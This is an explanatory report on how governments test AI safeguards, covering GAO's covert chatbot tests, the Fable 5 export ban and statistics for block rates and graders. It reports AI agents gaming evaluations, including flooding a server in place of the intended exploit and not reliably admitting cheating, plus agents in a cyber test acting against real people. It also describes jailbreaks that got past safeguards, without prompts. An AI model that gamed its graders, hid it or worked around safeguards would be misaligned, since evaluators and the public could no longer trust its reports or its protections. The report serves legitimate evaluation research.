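# Government tests of AI safeguards: what outsiders need to see to trust the result

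## What a government test of AI safeguards is

In a government test of AI safeguards, a public body tries to get harmful help from an AI model, such as instructions for building a weapon or working code for breaking into a computer network, and records how well the model's safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving such help. The companies that develop AI models build the safeguards and usually test them first. Governments test them too, partly because a company has an interest in the result and partly because officials have information about weapons and attackers that companies mostly lack. Most people who depend on the result take no part in the test and learn little about it beyond that result. Anthropic, a US company, itself announced what the government had found in testing its model Fable 5.

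### How a request passes through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. In many products, the question first goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the question gets through, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to decline such requests (trained refusal). If the model answers anyway, another classifier can check the answer and cut it off before it reaches the user.

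When a classifier flags a request, some developers' systems pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The weaker model has less knowledge that could be used to cause harm, and harmless users still get an answer. But this makes testing harder, because the tester has to find out which model wrote the answer.

Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer uses software and staff to check many conversations from one account for patterns that no single request would reveal, and warns or suspends the user if it finds one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI calls the principle behind such arrangements "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert the company.

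Products differ in which of these layers they have, and a test may include all of them or only some. A classifier may block a request that the model alone could easily be persuaded to answer. If the developer has exempted the tester's account from monitoring, the test leaves out the safeguard most likely to stop a persistent attacker. Readers therefore need to know which safeguards were switched on before they can interpret a finding that "the safeguards held".

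### Safeguard evaluations and capability evaluations

A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model work, while a capability evaluation measures what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs many capability evaluations as "capture the flag" exercises, which it describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The tester gives the model software tools and a target computer system with a "flag" hidden in it, and the model scores if it finds the flag.

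One example of a safeguard evaluation is the covert testing that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, ran in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks, two with explosives and two on the electrical grid. Safeguards on every platform responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable attack information from each platform in under 12 hours.

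The two kinds of test call for different versions of a model. Testers measuring capability want a model without safeguards, so AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version the public will get. Developers also frequently give the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A result from such a model cannot show how well the public product resists misuse. Press coverage tends to blur this distinction. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* calls the whole programme "safety testing", though it also explains that CAISI studies models with weakened safeguards to learn what they can do without them.

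### The testing bodies and their powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and gave it a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an executive order that required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

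Five developers have signed agreements with CAISI: Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. NIST, which reported that total, did not say how many evaluations tested safeguards rather than capabilities, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often CAISI has tried to break a safeguard.

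CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. In June 2026 it had no statute of its own, though a House committee had just advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed that month, does not change this. The order sets up a separate, classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the leading role, and asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that two congressmen introduced on 10 November 2026 would make review before release compulsory, but would give access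 to the NSA rather than CAISI.

UK AISI is part of the British government's technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests whether AI systems can be misused in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how well they can act on their own, and how strong their safeguards are. It has no statutory power over developers, so a company may decline to provide what AISI says good testing requires: the helpful-only model, a way to switch the safeguards on and off, talks with the company's own evaluators, and enough time before release. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took action against real people. It was ready to resume most of its work only around the start of October 2026, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

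GAO, by contrast, ordinarily reviews government programmes, and its own Kevin Walsh called the chatbot tests something of a deviation, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO demand records from federal agencies and sue for them. GAO may subpoena a private company's records only where another law, or the company's own agreement, already gives it access. It needed no records for the chatbot tests, because its investigators used products that anyone can use, without the developers' knowledge.

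The same law gives GAO a right to see the files of CAISI, which is part of a federal agency. Exceptions include records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. Even so, GAO has a stronger legal right to see what the government's testers wrote down than to learn what the companies know about their own products.

### First-party, second-party and third-party tests

In a first-party test, the developer examines its own product. A second-party test is run by someone with a business tie to the developer, such as a firm the developer pays to attack its safeguards or a large customer checking the product before buying it. A third-party test is run by someone with no commercial stake in the result.

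After the GAO tests, OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses GAO had reviewed and reran them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives. This was a first-party test, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* noted that no independent party had verified it. The result may well be right, but old requests are an easy test for a new model. A real attacker whose request fails will rephrase it, and an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI also tried rephrased requests.

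Government bodies count as third parties, and UK AISI justifies its work by its independence and lack of conflicts of interest. The third-party label fits GAO's covert tests well. It fits CAISI and UK AISI slightly less well because, although neither sells anything to developers, both need a developer's consent to see its next model before release.

### Who relies on the result

An outside party is anyone who must rely on a test without having taken part in it. For example, a hospital or bank has to decide whether to let its staff use the product, and a legislator has to decide whether voluntary testing is enough. Researchers have to decide whether to build on a result or try to overturn it. A foreign government has to decide whether to accept another country's test or pay for its own.

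These people need different things from the same test. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO work, called for legislation on the day it came out. For her purpose, a single success against each platform is strong evidence, because it proves that someone can get past the safeguards. The same result is almost useless to a bank choosing among the four products. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO did not disclose which platform gave which answers, and that it agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons.

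### The stages of a test

Legibility is how well an outsider can tell what the tester examined, how they examined it, and what the result supports. It varies from stage to stage. For example, a tester may publish the scoring rules but withhold the requests. A test has six stages, and the GAO case gives an idea of what an outsider can see at each.

Every test bears on a **claim** about the product, and claims that sound alike can differ greatly in strength. "Nobody has found a universal jailbreak" is a much stronger claim than "The model refuses most requests for help with explosives." A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful requests. GAO's readers can see that it asked whether people could use commercial AI tools to plan attacks. AISI writes down its methods and the form of its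 headline claims before it starts work on a model. This keeps the claim from changing once results arrive, but outsiders can check that only if AISI publishes the earlier document.

The **test set** is the collection of requests used to test the safeguard, with rules for scoring the answers. The block rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the safeguard stops, depends largely on what the set contains. The set should also include harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything has a perfect block rate but is useless. The share of harmless requests stopped by mistake is the false positive rate. Testers often keep the set from developers and the public so that nobody can train a model on it, which makes it a held-out set. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale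 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. GAO published its two scenarios but withheld the prompts.

A fixed list of requests tests a safeguard only against people who give up after one try. Red teaming is testing by people or programs that try to defeat a safeguard and adapt as they learn. The result depends on their skill, how long they spend and which version of the product they test. GAO disclosed a fair amount about these conditions. Its own investigators used common bypass techniques, spent less than 12 hours on each platform and tested the versions available in spring 2026. A safeguard that such attackers can defeat is weak. If it had held, the test would have shown little about whether specialists could defeat it in a month.

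**Scoring.** Testers must then decide whether each answer amounts to harmful help. AISI uses either human experts or a language model, calibrated on experts' scores, that grades answers against a written list of what a full answer contains. GAO's investigators checked answers by doing research, watching sites and consulting specialists. IBTimes UK reported that they found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed attack date on which no event was scheduled. For safety, they left some instructions untried. Testers must also judge whether a flawed plan counts as a failure of the safeguard, and a reader who sees only the final count cannot tell how they decided.

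The tester reports what it did to the developer, other officials or the public, and may give each a different version. GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November, with the developers' replies. By then, as Google pointed out, the models GAO had tested were no longer the current ones.

The **verdict** is the short statement that most people hear, and it can go wrong in two ways. First, readers may mistake an assessment (an account of what a tester did and found) for an approval (an authority's decision that something may go ahead) or an endorsement (public support for a product or its maker). Before it changed its name, AISI warned that the science was too young for its evaluations to certify any system as safe. Second, a verdict can go beyond what the test measured. GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or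 months". When Anthropic asked whether the tests had shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search, GAO replied that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

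## The Fable 5 case, in which the developer announced the government's finding

GAO published its own findings, but the public learned the result of CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which reported it in one sentence of a post about the model's return to the market.

### From release to return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. They passed these to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

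Anthropic reported in its launch post that a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing the safeguards, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that AISI had a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in multi-step tasks within days.

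Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw it and hadn't been told before then of a national security threat.

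On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either version. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. According to CyberScoop, the administration had reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no details in their letter to the company and provided evidence only verbally.

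CAISI's role at this point is unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a congressional hearing in July, a member pressed Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, on whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, and added that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of the risks of such models. It is unclear from that account whether CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before the ban.

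The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Since Mythos 5 is the version without cyber safeguards, he probably meant limits on who could use it rather than classifiers.

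On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both versions. His letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the letter without mentioning any test by CAISI. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

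### Why Anthropic called the bypass minor

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets only a little way past a classifier should reach only harmless material. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) places Amazon's bypass in or near that margin and describes what the model did as routine defensive work.

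Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. If attackers can get the same help from products that nobody has banned, the bypass gives them nothing new.

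Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, came to a similar view after reading Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She argues that their prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that a model that refuses such requests becomes worse at repairing software. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, which Anthropic had chosen to show her. The signatures therefore add little to what is known about the bypass.

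Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That may well be right, but the published comparison with weaker models supports it only for the tasks Amazon happened to choose. The flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, which is why weaker models found them too. To learn whether the bypass gave access to Fable 5's greater abilities, someone would have to try it on harder code, where the weaker models fail. Anthropic did not say whether it or CAISI had done so.

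### The 99% claim

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. The company reports that the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The claim concerns one technique. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, and the figure covers their methods only if they were the same as Amazon's. *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, by Jacobs, claims in a subheading that the new safeguards block "nearly all known exploits", which is far more than Anthropic claimed.

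One would also expect a high figure here, because Anthropic built the classifier specifically to catch this behaviour. Like OpenAI's rerun of GAO's old requests, the result does not show how the safeguard handles a new technique, or a variant of the old one that Anthropic did not foresee.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. So a user whose request counts among the 99% blocked may still get the help he asked for. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was harmless, but it means that the figure measures how often Fable 5 doesn't answer, which may differ from how often the user gets no help.

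### CAISI's reported verdict

Three sentences after giving the 99% figure, Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers have tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say who measured the 99% or that CAISI confirmed it, and CAISI's researchers could have reached their view without seeing the figure. Because the two claims appear in the same paragraph, a reader could easily conclude that the government had confirmed the figure.

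The sentence is also a paraphrase. "Agree" suggests that the researchers accepted a description, which may have been Anthropic's. It is also unclear whether they were speaking for CAISI or for themselves. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) attributes the words directly to the researchers, writing that they "described" the new safeguards that way, and leaves out the old safeguards.

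That omission matters because the strangest part of the verdict concerns the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past. The government had taken the model away from foreign users over that bypass. If CAISI's researchers still found those safeguards extraordinarily strong, the phrase must allow for safeguards that have been broken. It may mean that breaking them takes unusual skill or effort, or that other products have weaker ones. Anthropic had already made both points. SC Media reported that the company's launch documentation called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult", though not impossible, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June called them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

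For the same reason, readers can't tell from the verdict whether the safeguards improved. Two sets of safeguards can earn the same adjective even if one is much better, so CAISI may have measured a large difference, a small one or none. The only evidence readers have on whether the new classifier made Fable 5 safer is Anthropic's 99% figure, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for the old classifier.

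If anything, the verdict on the old safeguards supports Anthropic's argument that the ban was a mistake. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government lifted the ban because a weak product had become strong. The promises in Lutnick's letter more likely explain why the government lifted the ban, since he made them a condition of leaving the controls off.

### What a reader cannot learn from the post

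Anthropic's post is long, and it explains the company's general approach to safeguards in some detail. About the two tests it leaves out nearly everything that an outside party would need in order to judge them:

- How many requests lie behind the 99%, and where they came from. Without the number, nobody can say how precise the figure is. If the requests were the ones used to train the classifier, it shows even less.
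- Which variants the testers tried. They may have repeated Amazon's prompts word for word, or reworded them and applied them to other software.
- The scoring rule. Someone had to decide what counted as blocked, and whether the answers that got through were really too vague to be useful.
- The false positive rate, before and after the change.
- How long CAISI's researchers worked and what access they had. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions thousands of hours of red teaming before release, but that total combines the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff. Nor does either document show when CAISI tested the old safeguards, or whether its researchers could see which model had answered them. That is not obvious to a user: in Anthropic's coding tool the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.
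- Whether anyone at CAISI, or elsewhere in the government, disagreed.

CAISI could supply much of this, but web searches turn up no document from CAISI or NIST about the test. This may be due to a wider restriction. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models days after the June executive order.

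Fable 5 is public, and Anthropic has invited security researchers to look for jailbreaks and report them, so outsiders can attack the new safeguards themselves. But they cannot repeat the comparison with the old safeguards, because Anthropic brought the model back only with the new classifier.

### The rise in false positives and the pledge of access

Anthropic disclosed that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to refine it but gave no number for the increase. Its launch figure, that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions, cannot serve as a baseline. A false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are flagged, whereas the launch figure counts whole sessions and includes those in which the classifier was right.

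The missing rate matters for interpreting the 99%, because a developer can make a classifier catch more of a given technique in two ways. It can train the classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or it can make the classifier block more of everything that looks similar. Only the second necessarily stops more harmless work. Anthropic's admission suggests that at least some of the gain came that way, but without figures outsiders can't tell how much. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". By September Anthropic had loosened its rules somewhat. The next version, Fable 5.1, allows some searching for vulnerabilities, according to the documentation Anthropic published with it.

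In the same post, Anthropic promised the government more access. Officials will get early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. When it learns of a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and hand over the safeguard it builds in response for independent testing.

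If Anthropic keeps these promises, CAISI should be better able to judge the next repair than it was in June. For example, it could test the old and new safeguards on the same requests and measure the difference. But none of the promises commits either side to publishing the government's findings.

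## What goes into a test set and what a block rate can show

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier is a block rate:

block rate = harmful requests stopped ÷ harmful requests sent

The rest are misses, so a block rate of 99% means a miss rate of 1%. Researchers often report an attack success rate instead, which equals the miss rate if every request that gets through brings harmful help. The same sum for harmless requests gives the false positive rate:

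false positive rate = harmless requests stopped ÷ harmless requests sent

Both are simple fractions, but a tester can greatly raise or lower either one by choosing which requests to include and how to score the answers.

### Choosing the requests

To test how well a chatbot's safeguards stop people from getting help with breaking into company networks, a government tester starts with a threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they have to work with. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state these assumptions along with the requirement the safeguard has to meet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model mathematically as a rule for what counts as a harmful answer, a probability distribution over the things attackers ask for, and the conditions under which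 they work. A block rate is then an estimate of how often the safeguard would stop a request drawn from that distribution.

A safeguard might stop 99% of attacks by bored teenagers and 60% of attacks by a criminal group. A tester who assumes the attackers are teenagers will report 99%, which is correct for teenagers but not for the criminal group. Readers cannot tell whose attacks the figure describes unless the tester publishes the threat model.

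Testers next list the prohibited behaviours, such as writing ransomware or stealing passwords. Including flagrant crimes raises the block rate, because classifiers recognise them easily, while including borderline behaviours lowers it. Scanning a network for open ports, for example, can be the first step of an attack or part of an administrator's ordinary work. The average block rate also depends on the mix of requests. If nine in ten concern ransomware, the average is a poor measure of how well the safeguard blocks password theft. A reader would want the list and, for each behaviour, the block rate and the number of requests tested. Publishing the list should rarely help attackers, since testers can derive most of it from the usage policies that developers already publish.

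The tester then writes base requests, which ask for each behaviour in plain words. Some turn out to be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that rightly answers such a question gets a worse score. Requests can also be so crude that any filter would catch them, which improves the score. Readers can check for both faults if they see a random sample of the requests. When the requests are too dangerous to show, the next best evidence is a report from independent experts on how many they read and how many they judged harmful.

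Real attackers seldom ask so plainly, so the tester adds disguised variants of each base request. The tester may put the request into code or another language, replace telling words with euphemisms, or spread it over several messages that each look innocent. The block rate is most flattering when the test set leaves out these disguises, and nearly as flattering when it includes only disguises the developer has trained the classifier on.

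The tester also has to decide what to count. Suppose a test has 100 base requests with 20 variants each, and exactly one variant of each request gets through. The block rate is 95% if the tester counts variants but zero if the tester counts base requests, because an attacker could have obtained everything on the list. Readers therefore need to know the unit of counting before they compare any two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

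Finally, the set needs harmless look-alikes. These share words and subject matter with the harmful requests, but come from someone like an administrator repairing a flaw or a student asking how an old computer worm spread. A tester who uses cooking questions instead will find a false positive rate near zero for almost any classifier. Requests sampled from real traffic show how often the safeguard blocks ordinary users, while look-alikes written for the test show how well it separates harmless requests from similar harmful ones. A report that gives only one false positive rate should at least state which kind of request was used to measure it. Most look-alikes are safe to publish in full.

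### Deciding what counts as a miss

When UK AISI tested five models in May 2024, it scored separately whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed a task. A model can comply and still give a wrong answer, and the scoring rule determines whether that counts as a safeguard failure.

Partial refusals are just as hard to count. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to reading test records, with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI and several other organisations. Its example sorts a model's behaviour into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the model avoids the task without saying so) and persistent refusal.

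The block rate depends on the rule for what counts as a miss. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 960 outright, refuses 25 at first but then gives some help, complies with ten but gives wrong information, and complies correctly with five. The block rate is 96% if anything short of outright refusal is a miss, 98.5% if partial refusals count as blocked, and 99.5% if only correct, complete help is a miss. A tester who publishes the counts for all four outcomes lets readers apply their own rule. Publishing the rule before the test also shows that nobody chose it afterwards.

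A person or a program then has to apply the rule to thousands of answers. The simplest automatic grader looks for phrases such as "sorry" or "not able". Dubois and colleagues tried this and found it inadequate, because models refuse in many ways, some without the expected words. Testers therefore often use a language model as the grader, but some of these models give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from models similar to themselves, and sometimes a grader starts performing the task it should be grading.

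Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. Let m be the true miss rate, h the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average, the tester will then measure

measured miss rate = h × m + f × (1 − m)

When misses are rare, a grader can be right 98% of the time and still get the miss rate badly wrong. If the true miss rate is 1%, and the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 2% × 99%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of those recorded misses are false alarms. A grader that never raises a false alarm but overlooks half of the harmful answers understates the miss rate, measuring a true 2% as 1%.

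A comparison of two products can be unfair even when the same grader scores both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. They also cite a real case, in which an earlier study reported that its graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

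Testers judge how good a grader is by comparing its decisions with people's. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters for subjective judgements such as harmfulness, preferably raters who do not know what the grader decided. They also recommend checking answers that the grader did *not* flag. This matters for a block rate because if the grader flags ten answers in 1,000 and the tester rechecks only those ten, the recheck can lower the miss rate but never raise it.

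The raters will sometimes disagree, and the plain percentage of agreement is a poor measure of how much. Two raters who each mark 1% of answers as harmful at random will agree on about 98% of them. Statisticians therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A useful report would give such a measure, the number of answers that people checked, and both of the grader's error rates for each product tested. A tester who switches to a new grader model has to repeat these checks.

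### What transcripts reveal

Some scoring errors can be found only by reading the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. CAISI searched its old transcripts for one source of such errors, cheating by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how the tester has set it up. They distinguish finding the answer somewhere it should not have been available from satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

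In one of CAISI's examples, a model had to exploit a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead. The server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. In at least 4.8% of runs on this set of tasks, a model succeeded by cheating. On two other sets, the figures were between 0.1% and 0.3% for each kind of cheating. Staff confirmed every case, but they found the cases with an AI tool that may have missed others.

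UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's earlier search counted only the runs in which cheating produced a successful solution, so these figures don't necessarily show that cheating has become more common since then.

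These were capability tests, where cheating makes a model look more able than it is. In a safeguard test, the same grading error would make the safeguard look weaker, because a crashed server would be recorded as a successful attack. A low capability score can also result from refusals rather than lack of skill, and the score alone doesn't show which. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score on a set of hacking tasks and found that in several cases the model had refused to continue, sometimes on the grounds that a step was too dangerous.

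Outsiders can make such discoveries if they have the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a coding benchmark whose public logs let people work out how much a newly discovered loophole had affected past results. Testers who want to keep a held-out set can publish transcripts for a representative part of it or, if they can't, describe the test settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. Some transcripts from a safeguard test contain the harmful help itself. Transcripts of harmless requests that the safeguard blocked by mistake are much less risky to publish, and users would most like to see those.

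### How precise a block rate is

Even with perfect scoring, a block rate is an estimate from a sample. A tester who sent another 100 requests of the same kind would probably get a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the truth in at least 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the measured rate and n the number of requests:

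standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For 99 requests blocked out of 100, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% to 101%, even though a block rate can't exceed 100%. The formula relies on an approximation that works for large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for sets with fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation also works badly for rates close to 0% or 100%, where developers hope their safeguards' block rates will be.

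An exact interval avoids the problem. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would happen only 2.5% of the time. For one miss in 100 requests, the upper limit is 5.4%, because at that miss rate a tester would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one miss or none. The table gives exact intervals for invented tests that would each let a developer announce "99% blocked".

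| Harmful requests sent | Misses | True miss rate (95% exact interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 100 requests, a safeguard that lets through one attack in 50, twice the rate the headline suggests, would still block at least 99 about 40% of the time. Even if a tester sees no misses in n requests, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. So no misses in 300 requests is compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. To show that misses are rarer than one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 requests with no misses.

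Readers could work out these limits themselves if testers always published the number of requests sent and the number of misses. Many evaluators publish neither an interval nor the data needed to calculate one. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing test results, says that researchers have largely treated evaluation scores as exact measurements and left out the error bars.

What an interval means also depends on which questions it covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises guidance published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Testers can measure the first very precisely by asking the same questions many times, but the second is always less certain because they might have picked other questions. Two models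 can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Attackers can ask questions that aren't on the tester's list, so the wider population is nearly always what matters for a safeguard. A narrow interval for the fixed list would make the safeguard look more dependable than the test has shown.

NIST also describes a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is, which helps testers find faulty questions. When NIST applied the model to a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels matched the model's estimates only weakly. Testers who sort attacks into "basic" and "advanced" may judge difficulty no more accurately.

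Official guidance on safeguard tests is thinner. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks and leaves other kinds of test to future guidelines. An international network of government testing bodies excludes all safeguard tests from its best-practice document, even refusal tests that could be automated (NAAIMES, 2026). The statistics still apply well enough to a fixed list of harmful requests, but less well to attackers who adapt, because those attackers do not pick their requests at random.

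### Why 1,000 requests may count as 95

The intervals in the table assume that each request is an independent trial, but test sets often break this assumption. A tester who needs 1,000 requests may write 50 templates and fill each in 20 ways, changing only the name of the software under attack. If the classifier blocks one request from a template, it will probably block the other 19, so they add little information.

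Statisticians measure this with the correlation within a group, written ρ, which is 0 if results within a template are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With n requests in groups of size k, the number of independent requests that would be equally informative is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 requests, groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 95. Ten misses in 1,000 are then about as informative as one miss in 95 independent requests, and the upper limit on the true miss rate rises from 1.8% to roughly 5.7%.

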